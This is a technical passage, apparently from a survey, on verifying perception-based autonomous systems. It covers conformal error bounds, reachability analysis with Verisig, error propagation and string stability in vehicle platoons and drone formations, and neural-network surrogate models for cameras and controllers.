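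Treating each run as a single case, scored by its largest error, avoids this. Readings within a run may depend on one another in any way, provided that the runs are exchangeable. If the nine values above were the scores of nine runs, a new run would stay within 0.20 m from start to finish with a probability of at least 90 percent. But one large error in a run then raises the limit for every step. A 2024 method by Cleaveland, Lee, Pappas and Lindemann reduces this effect by giving each time step its own weight.

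### Dividing the state space

Perception error often depends more on the state than on the time. Images blur at high speed, and laser beams reflect badly at certain angles. *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Waite, Geng et al., 2025) therefore divides the state space into M regions and gives each its own error limit. A run's score in a region is the largest error that occurs there. Each limit fails with probability at most α/M, so by the union bound, all of them hold throughout a run with probability at least 1 − α. With seven regions and α = 0.05, α/M is about 0.7 percent.

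Using more regions separates good conditions from bad ones more finely, but each limit must then hold with higher confidence, which makes it larger. Waite and colleagues place the boundaries with a search program that minimises a weighted sum of the limits, giving more weight to frequently visited regions. A second version also gives more weight to early time steps, because early errors have longer to grow. The runs used to place the boundaries must be different from those used to set the limits. Otherwise the boundaries would fit the calibration runs better than new runs, and the calibration runs would no longer be exchangeable with new ones.

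Ten months later, Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) extended the method in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*. Regions can now be boxes in several dimensions, each with its own failure probability αᵢ, and these probabilities must add up to α. A genetic algorithm starts with 1,000 random divisions into regions. In each of 100 rounds, it keeps the better half and replaces the rest by combining and randomly altering the survivors.

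Both papers pass the limits to Verisig, a verifier for systems that switch between modes. Each region becomes a mode, and in region i Verisig widens the measurement by that region's limit ηᵢ in both directions before the controller acts on it. The rest is an ordinary worst-case analysis. If the perception error stays within the limits throughout a run, the computed sets contain that run, so the sets are valid with probability at least 1 − α. This probability is taken over starting states drawn as in the calibration runs, and it does not apply to each starting state separately.

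When a reachable set crosses a boundary between two regions, Verisig has to follow each possibility as a separate branch, so the number of branches can grow exponentially. Waite and colleagues remove a branch if its set lies inside that of another. Geng and colleagues also merge similar branches. Verisig describes each set by Taylor models, which are polynomials with an interval that covers their error. When there are more than a maximum of B branches, the program groups them into B clusters by the distance between their midpoints. It then replaces each cluster with the average of its Taylor models and widens the interval to cover every member. The result is still sound, but it may be larger.

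The first test was Mountain Car, the hill-climbing problem that Julian and Kochenderfer also used. A network estimated the car's position from an image, while the controller received the exact speed. Waite and colleagues recorded 4,000 runs of up to 90 steps with blurred images, although the network's training images had varied only in contrast. They used 500 runs to place the boundaries, 1,500 to set the limits and 2,000 for testing. At 95 percent confidence, the widest reachable set measured 0.115 with seven regions, 0.456 with two regions and 0.225 with the time-based method.

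Part of this advantage came from a weak comparison, because Waite and colleagues had tuned the time-based method on 100 runs. When Geng and colleagues tuned it on 200, the width of its widest set fell to 0.177. Their own sets were still smaller, with a total width of 4.36 over all steps compared with 5.51, but verification took 256 hours instead of 48. In the test runs, the errors stayed within the limits 95.2 percent of the time for the seven regions and 94.2 percent for the time-based method. Giving each region its own failure probability made little difference.

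The second test was a one-tenth-scale model racing car that took a corner using a laser scanner. The best state-based result covered 2.456 m² and the best time-based result 2.469 m², a difference of about half a percent. The verified distance from the wall was about 21 cm instead of 20 cm. The state-based limits were also more cautious than necessary, since 97.5 percent of test runs stayed within them. Most branches in this test came from the controller, which always steers fully left or fully right, so region boundaries added little to the computing time.

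Merging branches made verification of the racing car faster but could weaken the result. With at most 25 branches, verification took 49 hours and proved only that the car stays at least 9 cm from the wall. With 100 branches, it took 109 hours and proved 21 cm. Allowing 500 branches tripled the time without improving the distance, because the car passes closest to the wall before the branches become numerous.

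### How correct calculations give false bounds

Bounds estimated from samples apply to the conditions in which the data were collected. Hsieh and colleagues sampled straight roads by day and at dawn, so their results do not cover rain or night driving. The network's accuracy varied even within the sampled conditions, with a larger share of estimates falling inside the permitted balls when the test included only two-lane roads. Waite and colleagues' limits held under blur that was absent from the training data, because the calibration runs contained the same blur. If the blur had appeared only after calibration, the new runs would not have been exchangeable with the calibration runs, and the 95 percent guarantee would not have applied. Changing the controller can have the same effect because the system then visits different states, a problem Waite and colleagues leave to future work.

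Discarding outliers can also invalidate a bound. Suppose an analyst measures 100 errors, and in ten of them the network failed to detect the vehicle ahead and was wrong by more than 1 m. The 95 percent limit is the 96th smallest error, so it exceeds 1 m. If the analyst deletes the ten cases as glitches, the limit becomes the 87th smallest of the remaining 90 errors and may be as small as 0.2 m. But the network will still miss vehicles in use, so the limit will hold for only about 86 percent of new readings. Deleting such cases is legitimate only if the vehicle can recognise and reject the same readings while driving. The model must then include what the controller does without those readings.

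The results for lane keeping, the farm robot, Mountain Car and Acrobot raise a similar problem because they all come from simulators. Waite and colleagues note that physical models of laser scanners cannot easily account for reflections, and they leave the transfer from simulation to real systems open. An analyst can recalibrate a sampled bound with the real sensor. A geometric bound requires evidence that real images stay within the computed pixel limits, because one shadow missing from the model can put them outside those limits.

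In a swarm, the error can also depend on where the other agents are. Follower 2's camera may see both follower 1 and the leader, and it may measure the gap less accurately when the two appear close together, so its error depends on g₁ as well as g₂. Calibrating behind a vehicle at constant speed would cover only g₁ = 0 and could miss the largest errors. The contract must therefore be |e₂| ≤ η(g₁, g₂), and its calibration runs must include the vehicles ahead. Follower 2's perception limit then depends on follower 1's guarantee for g₁, so a larger error at follower 1 can both disturb follower 2's motion and make its camera less accurate. Hsieh also applies perception abstractions to a drone formation that steers by camera.

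## How one agent's error reaches the others

A limit on each agent's perception error covers that agent's own mistakes, but the mistakes of other agents can reach it too. They can do so in four ways:

- Through a wrong move. If follower 1 speeds up by mistake, follower 2 has to close the wider gap.
- Through a wrong message. If a drone reports an obstacle 2 m from its true position, every drone that plans around the report makes the same 2 m error, however good its own sensors are.
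- Through a shared image or map. A landmark 1 m out of place on a map shifts the estimated position of every vehicle that navigates by it.
- Through a common cause. Fog makes all the cameras in a group less accurate at once, although no agent passes anything to another.

### Delayed and lost messages

Messages can also protect an agent from its neighbours' mistakes. Suppose follower 1 reports its correction to follower 2, which adds the reported value m₁ to its own correction, so that u₂ = 0.5(g₂ + e₂) + m₁. Substituting this into g₂′ = g₂ + u₁ − u₂ gives

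g₂′ = 0.5g₂ − 0.5e₂ + (u₁ − m₁).

Only the difference between the actual and the reported correction still disturbs follower 2. If that difference is at most c metres per step, follower 2's gap error is at most b = 0.2 + 2c, by the earlier formula.

| Value that follower 2 uses for m₁ | Largest difference c (m per step) | Limit on follower 2's gap error (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Follower 1's current correction | 0 | 0.2 |
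| Zero, as if there were no messages | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Follower 1's correction one step earlier | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| An older correction of any age | 0.4 | 1.0 |

Follower 1's corrections never exceed 0.2 m, so two of them can differ by at most 0.4 m. For consecutive steps, follower 1's equation of motion reduces this to 0.3 m. In this model every message takes one step to arrive, so the first row is unattainable. A message that is one step old gives a weaker guarantee than no message at all. A follower that ignores messages has a limit of 0.6 m, while one that keeps reusing the last message it received has a limit of 1.0 m.

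An old measurement has the same effect as an inaccurate one. If a reading is τ steps old and the measured quantity changes by at most ρ per step, the limit on the perception error rises from η to η + τρ. For follower 1, a gap measured one step ago differs from the current gap by follower 1's own last correction, which is at most 0.5(b + 0.2). Its gap error never exceeds its largest perception error, so

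b = 0.2 + 0.5(b + 0.2),

which gives b = 0.6 m. A delay of one step therefore triples the limit that this method can prove.

If messages are lost at random, an analyst may settle for a weaker claim. *Stochastic String Stability of Vehicle Platoons via Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control* (2019) describes a controller that keeps disturbances from growing along the average trajectory and minimises the variance around it, though individual runs can still leave the safe band.

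### One bound for the whole group

Let bᵢ be a limit on the size of agent i's deviation from its intended state. The limits for all agents form a list b, and one step of the group changes it to

b′ = Mb + c.

The entry of the matrix M in row i and column j is the largest share of agent j's deviation that can appear at agent i one step later. The entry cᵢ collects whatever else can disturb agent i in one step, including perception error, delay and wind. If all deviations start at zero, the limit after k steps is

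c + Mc + M²c + … + Mᵏ⁻¹c.

The first term contains the newest disturbances, the second those that have had one step to spread, and so on. The sum stays finite if the spectral radius of M, the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues, is below one. It then approaches

b = (I − M)⁻¹c,

where I is the identity matrix. *Sufficient Conditions for String Stability* (2025) describes this kind of reasoning, with limits on the influence between agents and on the size of the disturbances, as a main tool for guarantees that do not depend on the number of agents.

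Two agents that react to each other show why the spectral radius matters. Suppose that at each step, each agent keeps half of its own deviation, picks up 0.3 of the other's, and is disturbed by 0.1 m. The spectral radius is 0.8, and the limits on both agents' deviations settle at 0.1/(1 − 0.8) = 0.5 m. If each instead picks up 0.6 of the other's deviation, the spectral radius is 1.1 and the limits grow without bound, although the limit for either agent alone would settle at 0.2 m.

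In the line of vehicles, each follower after the first obeys

gᵢ′ = 0.5gᵢ + 0.5gᵢ₋₁ − 0.5eᵢ + 0.5eᵢ₋₁.

Taking the worst case of every term gives

b₁′ = 0.5b₁ + 0.1

bᵢ′ = 0.5bᵢ + 0.5bᵢ₋₁ + 0.2  for i = 2, 3, and so on.

Half of the 0.2 m comes from the follower's own camera and half from the camera of the vehicle ahead. The limits approach 0.2, 0.6, 1.0 and 1.4 m for followers 1 to 4. Follower 3's limit just fits inside the 1 m safe band, and the check is inconclusive for follower 4.

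Every entry of (I − M)⁻¹ on or below the diagonal is 2, so a follower's limit is twice the sum of its own entry in c and the entries of all followers ahead of it. A disturbance at the front therefore adds as much to the tenth follower's limit as to the second's.

These limits are larger than the true ones because they allow for follower 1 making its largest correction in the same direction at every step. In practice, each such correction changes follower 1's gap, which reduces the next correction. The true limits also grow with the length of the line.

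A perception contract changes M as well as c. Under the contract |eᵢ| ≤ 0.1 + 0.1|gᵢ| from the previous section, both 0.5s become 0.55, and the last terms fall to 0.05 and 0.1 m. The limits for the first four followers are then 0.11, 0.36, 0.66 and 1.03 m. All four are lower than before, but follower 4 is still slightly outside the band. In longer lines the advantage disappears, because a larger gap error now also makes the camera less accurate.

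### Stable at every length, but not for all lengths

The spectral radius of M is 0.5 for any number of vehicles. If the cameras became perfect, every gap error would shrink to zero, so the line is stable at every length. But the limit for follower i is (0.4i − 0.2) m, which grows with i, so no single limit holds for lines of every length.

String stability is the stronger property that rules this out. *String stability and a delay-based spacing policy for vehicle platoons* (Besselink and Johansson, 2017) defines it as having one bound on the deviations that holds for any number of vehicles, given limits on the starting errors and on the disturbances at each vehicle. The paper proves that a line of vehicles has this property if each vehicle is stable on its own and a deviation of up to r in the vehicle ahead adds at most γr to the vehicle's own deviation, with γ below one.

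In the running example γ is 0.5/(1 − 0.5) = 1, so each follower's limit is the limit of the one ahead plus 0.4 m. If the coupling were 0.25 instead of 0.5 and nothing else changed, γ would be 0.5. The limits would then be 0.2, 0.5, 0.65 and 0.725 m, and none would exceed 0.8 m however long the line. Besselink and Johansson also give an example with γ = 2, in which a constant disturbance of 1 at every vehicle causes deviations of 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on. That chain too is stable at every fixed length.

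*Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar condition for groups with neural controllers, including groups that do not form a line. Each row of M must add up to at most 1 − ε for some positive ε. No limit can then exceed the largest entry of c divided by ε, whatever the size of the group. The condition fails in the running example because every row after the first adds up to exactly 1. The paper applies the condition to learned certificates, which are functions of each agent's state, and uses a network verifier to check the inequality.

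The result of a string stability test depends on which vehicles the tester disturbs. If only follower 1's camera makes errors, c is 0.1 m for the first two followers and zero for the rest. The limits are then 0.2 m for follower 1 and 0.4 m for every other follower, even in a line of a thousand. *Network Systems and String Stability* (2017) gives a formal example of a system that passes when one agent is disturbed but fails when all of them can be. A road test in which only the leader brakes could miss the growth in the same way.

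Changing the gain would not fix the running example. Besselink and Johansson cite a proof that, if vehicles keep a constant distance, no linear controller that measures only the vehicle ahead can make disturbances die out along the line. One remedy is to let the desired distance grow with speed, which smooths the movements of the vehicle in front. Another is to give every vehicle information about the leader. According to *On Disturbance Propagation in Vehicular Platoons with Different Communication Ranges* (2022), this can restore string stability at constant distance, but string stability is not guaranteed when the communication range is limited.

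If each follower in the running example instead steers by its distance from the leader, again with an error of at most 0.2 m, each vehicle stays within 0.2 m of its assigned place. No gap error then exceeds 0.4 m, however many vehicles there are. But the last vehicle must be able to determine its distance from the leader as accurately as the first follower does.

With a learned controller, the network may amplify disturbances. In *Residual Learning-Based Control of Vehicle Platoons with ℓ₂ Stability Guarantees*, Delgado, Nguyen and Taghavifar (2026) use a small network to add a correction to a conventional controller. After training, they adjust the network's weights so that the sum of its squared outputs over all time can never exceed a fixed multiple of the sum of its squared inputs. If that multiple is small enough, the line of vehicles is string stable. In a test with a leader and two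 followers, the network reduced the typical spacing error by 41 percent for the first follower and 12 percent for the second.

Two followers are too few to show whether errors grow along a line, so only the proof supports the result for longer lines. The proof leaves out motor limits and assumes that the squared disturbances have a finite sum. A camera that always reads 0.2 m too high violates this assumption because its error never shrinks.

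### Errors that all followers share

The limits of 0.2, 0.6, 1.0 and 1.4 m allow neighbouring cameras to err in opposite directions. Suppose instead that all followers make the same error e at each step. The two error terms in the equation for gᵢ′ then cancel, which leaves

gᵢ′ = 0.5gᵢ + 0.5gᵢ₋₁.

Each new gap error is the average of two old ones. Follower 1's gap error stays within 0.2 m as before, and the average of two errors within 0.2 m is also within 0.2 m, so every gap error stays within 0.2 m however long the line is. The line as a whole can still stretch. With a constant error of −0.2 m, the tenth follower ends up 2 m further back than intended.

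The errors cancel only if they are equal at the same moment. With a shared map, this happens only if all vehicles use the same misplaced landmark at once. If they pass it one after another, the first vehicle's estimate jumps while the second's is still correct, and during that time their errors differ by the full size of the jump.

Fog raises the error limit for every camera, but it doesn't make the errors equal. One follower's camera may read too high while the next one's reads too low. If fog doubles the limit from 0.2 to 0.4 m, all the bounds double, and follower 2's rises from 0.6 to 1.2 m, outside the safe band. An analyst who assumes that fog causes the same error in every camera would wrongly conclude that every gap stays within 0.4 m.

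### A drone formation that steers by camera

*Assuring Safety of Vision-Based Swarm Formation Control* (Hsieh, Koh and colleagues, 2022) tracks perception error through an entire group of drones. The drones use no neural networks. Their vision software matches image features, and their controller is a fixed averaging rule. But the proof uses only a bound on the perception error, so a learned estimator that met the same bound could replace the vision software.

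A leader and N followers fly in formation, each with a downward-facing camera. At each step, a follower takes an image and receives the image taken by the drone ahead. The software matches features that appear in both images. With at least eight matches, it can calculate the rotation between the two cameras and the direction from one to the other, and it gets the distance from the drone's altitude and orientation. An image that a follower takes and passes on is used in both its own estimate and that of the drone behind it, so one bad image can spoil both.

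The estimates become less accurate as the drones move apart, so Hsieh and colleagues round each relative position to a grid whose spacing grows with distance. The permitted distances are powers of a constant a > 1, and the permitted directions are equally spaced. The controller uses only the rounded values. The perception contract requires every estimate to round to the drone's true grid position, so the estimated distance must be right to within a factor of √a. As long as the contract holds, the controller receives the same values it would with perfect sensors.

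The rest of the proof concerns whole numbers. Let zᵢ be the number of grid steps by which follower i's distance from the drone ahead exceeds its target. At each time step the model picks two followers i and j at random and updates both:

zᵢ′ = zᵢ + round(ω(zⱼ − zᵢ))

zⱼ′ = zⱼ + round(ω(zᵢ − zⱼ)),

where ω lies between 1/2 and 3/4. With ω = 0.6, the values 2 and −2 both become 0. The values 1 and 0 change places, so a surplus can wander through the group until it meets a deficit. This is a known algorithm called quantised consensus, and an existing theorem states that all values end up equal or one step apart. Directions follow the same rule.

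The sum of the values never changes, so the drones reach their formation only if it starts at zero. For example, if every distance is one step too long, the updates change nothing. The values also never leave the range of the starting values, so if every distance starts far enough from both the minimum and the maximum safe distance, they all stay between those limits.

The grid must be fine enough for such a start to exist. For example, suppose the safe distances are between 2 and 20 m and the target is 10 m for every pair. With a = 1.26, estimates may be wrong by about 12 percent, and the drones can start at grid distances from 2.5 to 16 m. With a = 10, estimates may be wrong by a factor of three, but the only nearby grid distances are 1, 10 and 100 m, and no start meets the condition.

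To find a suitable a, Hsieh and colleagues sampled 10,000 relative positions at distances of 2 to 20 m in AirSim, a photorealistic simulator. They fitted one bound that covered 99 percent of the estimates and a narrower one that covered 90 percent. Beyond about 15 m many estimates were far off, because the two images overlapped too little to yield eight matches.

They then repeated the fit at five fog levels. The value of *a* needed to cover 99 percent of the estimates grew faster than exponentially with the fog level. In dense fog it became too large for any start to meet the safety condition, so the proof no longer applied. In one mountain scene, the software found only one matching feature in dense fog.

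### From 99 percent of samples to every reading

The theorem requires the contract to hold at every reading, but the fitted bound covers only 99 percent of the samples. If each reading had an independent 99 percent chance of meeting the contract, the probability that 1,000 readings would all meet it would be 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004. A flight can easily need that many readings. Hsieh and colleagues' upper limit on the average time to reach the formation grows roughly with the fourth power of the number of followers. With a range of eight grid steps, the limit is 360 updates for four followers and 17,820 for ten.

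A single violation can break the safety argument. Suppose two distances are exactly right, but the software measures one as a step too long. With ω = 0.6, the rule rounds 0.6 up to a full step and lengthens the other distance, which the software measured correctly. That distance is now outside the range the proof relies on.

The figure of 0.00004 holds only if errors are independent. Real camera errors tend to cluster, which makes a flawless flight more likely but also makes failures more severe. The samples may also overstate the problem for a compact formation, because more than a quarter of the distance range was beyond 15 m, where the software performs worst. A better estimate would come from collecting data on whole flights at the intended distances and applying conformal prediction to the largest error in each flight.

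Hsieh and colleagues also assume that all drones take their images at the same moment and exchange them instantly. They call this an idealisation and propose counting movement during a delay as perception error. This could use up most of the allowed error. If two drones 5 m apart can move 0.5 m relative to each other during the delay, the delay alone can cause a 10 percent error, and a grid with a = 1.26 allows only about 12 percent in total.

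The safety condition covers only the distance between each drone and the one ahead, so it does not rule out a collision between drone 2 and the leader while both keep a safe distance from drone 1.

The update rule also changes two relative positions and leaves all others unchanged, which a real formation cannot do by moving one drone. Suppose drones 1 and 2 are 4 m and 5 m behind the leader, so the distances are 4 m and 1 m, and both targets are 2 m. With a = 2, the rule corrects both distances in one update, which requires drone 1 to move to 2 m behind the leader and drone 2 to 4 m. Every drone further back must then move forward by 1 m at the same time to keep its own distance, and the model leaves unspecified how it would detect the need to move.

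Hsieh's thesis analyses a similar formation without rounding. Each drone compares its image with those of all its neighbours and moves according to the sum of the differences from its targets. Hsieh derives a limit on the final position errors that is proportional to the worst perception error and grows with the number of drones. In ten simulated flights with three drones and ten with four, the distances stayed within the computed limits, though some came close. The limits also held in two levels of light fog, with a separate perception bound for each. In denser fog the limit can exceed the intended distance between drones, and Hsieh notes that they may then collide.

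If every drone observes every other, the bound grows with the number of drones because of the proof, not the formation. Let γ now be the worst perception error and n the number of drones. The controller reduces the position error between any two drones at a rate of n times that error, while perception errors can increase it at a rate of at most 2(n − 1)γ. The position error therefore settles below 2γ for any number of drones. But larger formations contain pairs further apart, and in Hsieh's samples the perception error rose sharply beyond about 14 m.

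## Replacing neural networks with simpler models of bounded error

The calculations for the line of vehicles use the rule 0.5(gᵢ + eᵢ) in place of a neural network and assume the two never differ. A trained network would differ slightly from the rule at almost every input, so a proof about the rule covers the network only if the analyst bounds this difference and accounts for it.

### When a replacement is sound

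Let π be the network, π̂ the surrogate model and D a set of inputs. The difference between the two must have a known limit ε on the whole of D:

|π(y) − π̂(y)| ≤ ε  for every y in D.

The analyst must also let the surrogate's command vary by up to ε in either direction at every step. The analysis then always includes the network's actual command, so the computed sets contain every state the real loop can reach. An average difference of ε on test data is not enough, because the difference at a single input can be much larger.

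The inequality also has to hold wherever the system goes, so each step requires a domain check. The analyst widens the computed set by the perception error and confirms that all the resulting inputs lie in D before using ε to compute the next set. If any of these inputs fall outside D, the proof stops at that step, even if the later sets look small. The analyst can then prove a bound over a larger domain, where ε is usually larger too, or split the starting states into smaller pieces.

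### Four descriptions of one unit

Many neural networks consist of rectified linear units, or ReLUs. Each computes a weighted sum z of its inputs, then outputs a = max(0, z). The weighted sum is linear and easy to analyse. If z can only be positive or only be negative, the whole unit is linear. Unstable units, for which z can take either sign, are harder to analyse. For example, if z lies between −1 and 2, an interval bound places a between 0 and 2 but discards how a depends on z.

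A mixed-integer encoding describes the unit exactly with a variable β that is either 0 or 1:

a ≥ 0,  a ≥ z,  a ≤ 2β,  a ≤ z + 1 − β.

These constraints force a = z when β = 1 and a = 0 when β = 0. Every unstable unit needs its own β, so 30 unstable units give more than a billion combinations. Solvers can rule out most combinations without examining them, but the worst-case solving time still grows exponentially with the number of unstable units. Analysts can also use this encoding to search backward from a collision, as described in a later section.

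Linear bounds enclose the unit between straight lines. The best upper line joins the two ends of the graph:

a ≤ (2/3)(z + 1).

Any line a ≥ sz with a slope s between 0 and 1 is a valid lower bound. If the analyst keeps both lower lines, a ≥ 0 and a ≥ z, the result is exact at both ends of the range. At z = 0, where the unit outputs 0, it still permits values of a up to 0.67. Faster methods keep only one lower line and must choose its slope.

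Quadratic constraints express the unit through products:

a ≥ 0,  a ≥ z,  a(a − z) = 0.

They are exact, but the product makes them hard to optimise over. A semidefinite program replaces a², az and z² with new variables and requires only that the matrix containing them has no negative eigenvalues. With the range of z added as (z + 1)(2 − z) ≥ 0, this permits values of a up to 0.71 at z = 0, slightly more than the linear bound. The benefit appears when there are several units. Any two ReLUs satisfy

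(a₁ − a₂)² ≤ (z₁ − z₂)(a₁ − a₂),

so two units with the same input must have the same output. Separate linear bounds would let one output 0 and the other 0.67. The next section describes a semidefinite program for groups of agents.

A polynomial model, such as the Taylor models that Verisig uses, is a polynomial with an error interval, called the remainder. On the range from −1 to 2,

max(0, z) = (2/9)(z + 1)² + r,  with r between −0.23 and 0.125.

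The remainder is about 0.35 wide, while a straight line with a constant remainder would need a width of 0.67. A verifier carries the polynomial through many steps, so the later states remain functions of the starting state. The polynomial can also follow a curved set that no box or polytope fits closely. But the number of terms grows quickly with the number of variables and the degree, and the remainders accumulate over time.

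Remainders depend strongly on the input range. Some networks use the smooth function tanh instead of the ReLU. The polynomial y − y³/3 stays within 0.004 of tanh y for inputs between −0.5 and 0.5, but errs by up to 0.095 between −1 and 1. Using the 0.004 remainder on the wider range would make a proof unsound.

### From one unit to the closed loop

Two ReLUs are enough to reproduce the controller of the running example exactly:

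0.5y = 0.5 max(0, y) − 0.5 max(0, −y).

Suppose follower 1 has perfect perception and a gap error between −1 and 1 m. Its next gap error is g₁ − u₁, and the range computed for it depends on how the analyst describes the two units.

| Description of the network | Range of the next gap error (m) |
|---|---|
| A separate range for the command | −1.5 to 1.5 |
| Linear bounds with lower slopes of 0 | −1 to 1 |
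| Linear bounds with lower slopes of 0.5 | −0.75 to 0.75 |
| Exact encoding | −0.5 to 0.5 |

The first row is so wide because it combines a gap error of 1 m with a command of −0.5 m, although the network would command +0.5 m at that error. Repeating this calculation makes the set grow by half at every step, while the true gap error shrinks by half. Changing the slopes of the lower lines improves the result without extra computation, so many verifiers search for good slopes automatically. Splitting the range at zero removes the error because both units are linear on each half.

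Larger networks show the same trade-off between tightness and cost. Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, compared four methods on networks that turn a state into an image of 96 by 96 pixels and the image into a command. They ran each method from ten boxes of starting states over 20 steps and measured the width of the computed range for the safety margin. The averages for two of their four test systems were:

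| Method | Braking car: width | Braking car: seconds | Cart-pole: width | Cart-pole: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | 1.960 | 0.13 | 0.695 | 0.07 |
| Linear bounds, forward and backward | 0.624 | 1.85 | 0.013 | 0.81 |
| Linear bounds, backward only (CROWN) | 0.231 | 97.7 | 0.010 | 52.9 |
| Star sets | 0.205 | 149 | 0.010 | 894 |

A star set describes the outputs together with linear constraints on the inputs that produce them, so it preserves the relation between inputs and outputs. Geng and colleagues chose the second method because they needed thousands of runs, and splitting the starting states can make up for a looser bound. The widths varied greatly between starting boxes, so the ratios in the table may not hold for other problems.

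The size and type of the network also affect how much can be verified. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, tested three networks that estimate a car's distance from an obstacle. In about 10 hours on one graphics processor, they verified 120 cells of starting states with a convolutional network of 98,000 parameters. They verified 55 cells with a network of similar size that used attention, which weighs different parts of an image against one another, and 10 with an attention network of 1.73 million parameters. But the largest network misjudged distances by 0.17 m on average, compared with 0.38 m for the other two. Choosing the network that is easiest to verify may therefore mean accepting a larger perception error.

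### A generated image in place of the camera

Computing these bounds requires a formula for the component being replaced, which a neural network's weights provide but a camera lacks. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) replaced the camera with a generative adversarial network, in which one network is trained to produce images and another to distinguish them from real ones.

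The test system was an aircraft that taxis down a runway with a camera on its wing. The generator takes the aircraft's distance from the centreline, its heading error and two latent variables, which stand for everything else that affects the image, such as whether a dash of the centreline is in view. Its output goes into the controller's network. The combined network has four inputs instead of the 128 pixels of an 8-by-16 image, and existing verifiers can handle it.

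Katz and colleagues trained the generator on 10,000 images from a flight simulator. They then trained a smaller network, with four hidden layers of 256 units, to imitate it, because most verifiers could not process the original. They divided the states into 16,384 cells and bounded the steering command in each. For starts within 10 m of the centreline and 10 degrees of the right heading, the computed set of reachable states shrank to a small region near the centre within 16 seconds and then stopped changing.

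This proof holds for every image the generator can produce in the analysed range of latent variables. To measure how well these images cover the simulator's, Katz and colleagues computed the distance from each training image to the nearest generated one. The distances show which of two generators fits better, but they do not bound the steering error, and the analysis includes no margin for the difference between generated and simulator images. They also tested the generator on the images they had trained it on, so the results may overstate its fit to new images.

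A poor generator can make verification easier. One of the small generators that Katz and colleagues trained mostly produced views of the runway between the dashes. A proof with that generator would have had to cover fewer images, so a small reachable set is not evidence of a good surrogate. They rejected this generator after measuring its fit. They also narrowed the range of the latent variables from ±1 to ±0.8 because values near the edges often produced distorted images. This barely affected the fit by their measure, but the proof does not cover any real view that only the excluded values could reproduce.

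### Removing unnecessary conservatism

In *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-Based Neural Network Control Systems*, Cai, Fan and Bak identified two reasons why the sets computed by Katz and colleagues are larger than necessary. One-step error arises because the analysis bounds the steering command separately from the state, as in the first row of the table for follower 1. Multi-step error arises because the analysis rounds each set outward to whole cells before the next step.

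To reduce the one-step error, Cai and colleagues analysed the generator, the controller and the equations of motion together. They first added the equations as a final layer of the network. This failed for the aircraft because the verifier's first rough bounds on the steering angle went beyond 90 degrees, where the tangent in the equations becomes infinite. They then computed star sets for the network, replaced the equations with a linear model, and added the largest possible linearisation error. To reduce the multi-step error, they joined several steps into one larger network and rounded only at the end.

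From a single starting cell, the original method reached 55 cells after two steps. Analysing the components together reduced this to 40, and joining the two steps reduced it to 25. In the longer test, the sets stopped changing at 661, 383 and 240 cells respectively.

The second test was a car that has to brake for a stationary vehicle, using 32 by 32 pixel images. Analysing one step at a time proved none of the 10,000 cells safe, not even those in which the car was 60 m away and almost at rest. At 0.3 m/s, the car moves 1.5 cm in one 0.05-second control step, but rounding adds a whole 0.6 m cell. After 100 steps, the computed set reaches the obstacle. Joining two steps proved 384 cells safe, and joining three proved 2,669. Simulations found a collision in 3,463 cells, which left 3,868 undecided.

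Slowing the controller from 20 to 5 commands per second reduced the undecided share from 38.7 to 3.5 percent, because the sets were rounded fewer times. But simulations found collisions in 4.4 percent more cells with the slower controller, so a controller that is easier to verify is not necessarily safer.

Akinwande and colleagues later decided all 10,000 cells with the same generator. Of the 3,868 cells that Cai and colleagues could not decide, 3,867 were safe and one was unsafe, so almost all the uncertainty had come from the earlier method. Forward analysis proved 2,208 of the safe cells safe, backward analysis 1,105, tighter bounds and further splitting 551, and joining several steps only three. A set of 5,000 random simulations had not detected the unsafe cell. The analysis took 1,043 hours on a graphics processor, all but about 13 of them on the 3,868 previously undecided cells.

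### How closely the surrogate matches the camera

Deciding every cell does not make the generator more realistic. The generator in the braking test scored 0.449 on images that Akinwande and colleagues had kept out of training, on a similarity scale where identical images score 1. Their model scored 0.713 with 30,000 parameters instead of 430,000. Its latent variables represent physical quantities such as lighting, so an analyst can say which conditions a proof covers. The proof also lets these conditions change at every step, which is a cautious assumption because they stayed fixed during the training runs.

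Akinwande and colleagues used a model of this kind for colour images to prove 4,677 cells safe and find failures in 3,498. They had not yet analysed 1,822 of the remaining 1,825. They used a convolutional perception network because the benchmark's attention network would have taken too much computation to verify. They also state that no formal guarantee connects their model to the camera, and that all their images were simulated.

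Geng and colleagues removed the latent variables in *Action-Guided Reachability*. Their model produces exactly one image for each state, and its training penalises errors in the controller's command as well as in the image, because a small image error can still change the command. For Mountain Car, the command penalty reduced the average command error from 0.248 to 0.018, although the image error rose slightly. The computed ranges for the safety margin were 1.9 to 69 times narrower than with a generative adversarial network.

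Part of this improvement comes from leaving out real variation, since a model with one image per state cannot represent a change in the weather. The reported command errors are averages on test images. Geng and colleagues compute sound sets for the surrogate loop but do not widen them by a limit on the command error, so their proof does not extend to the camera. A very large penalty on command errors also makes the model fit one controller instead of the camera, and retraining that controller could invalidate the model.

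### Small controllers that imitate large ones

A surrogate can also replace the camera and the controller together. Geng, Baldauf and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging Dimensions*, trained small networks to imitate an image-based controller using the exact state as input, so the analysis does not involve images. Training reduces both the imitation error and the Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the output changes with the input. Smoother networks are easier to bound. If the two aims conflict, reducing the imitation error takes priority.

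The difference between the large and small controllers still needs a limit, and Geng and colleagues estimate it by conformal prediction, as introduced in the section on perception error. They divide the starting states into regions and simulate 60 runs in each. At a confidence of 95 percent, the limit is the 58th smallest difference. They tried two versions:

- The trajectory limit compares the states that the two controllers reach over a whole run. The analyst adds it to the finished reachable sets.
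- The action limit compares the controllers' commands. The analyst adds it to the remainder of the Taylor model at every step, so its effects can accumulate.

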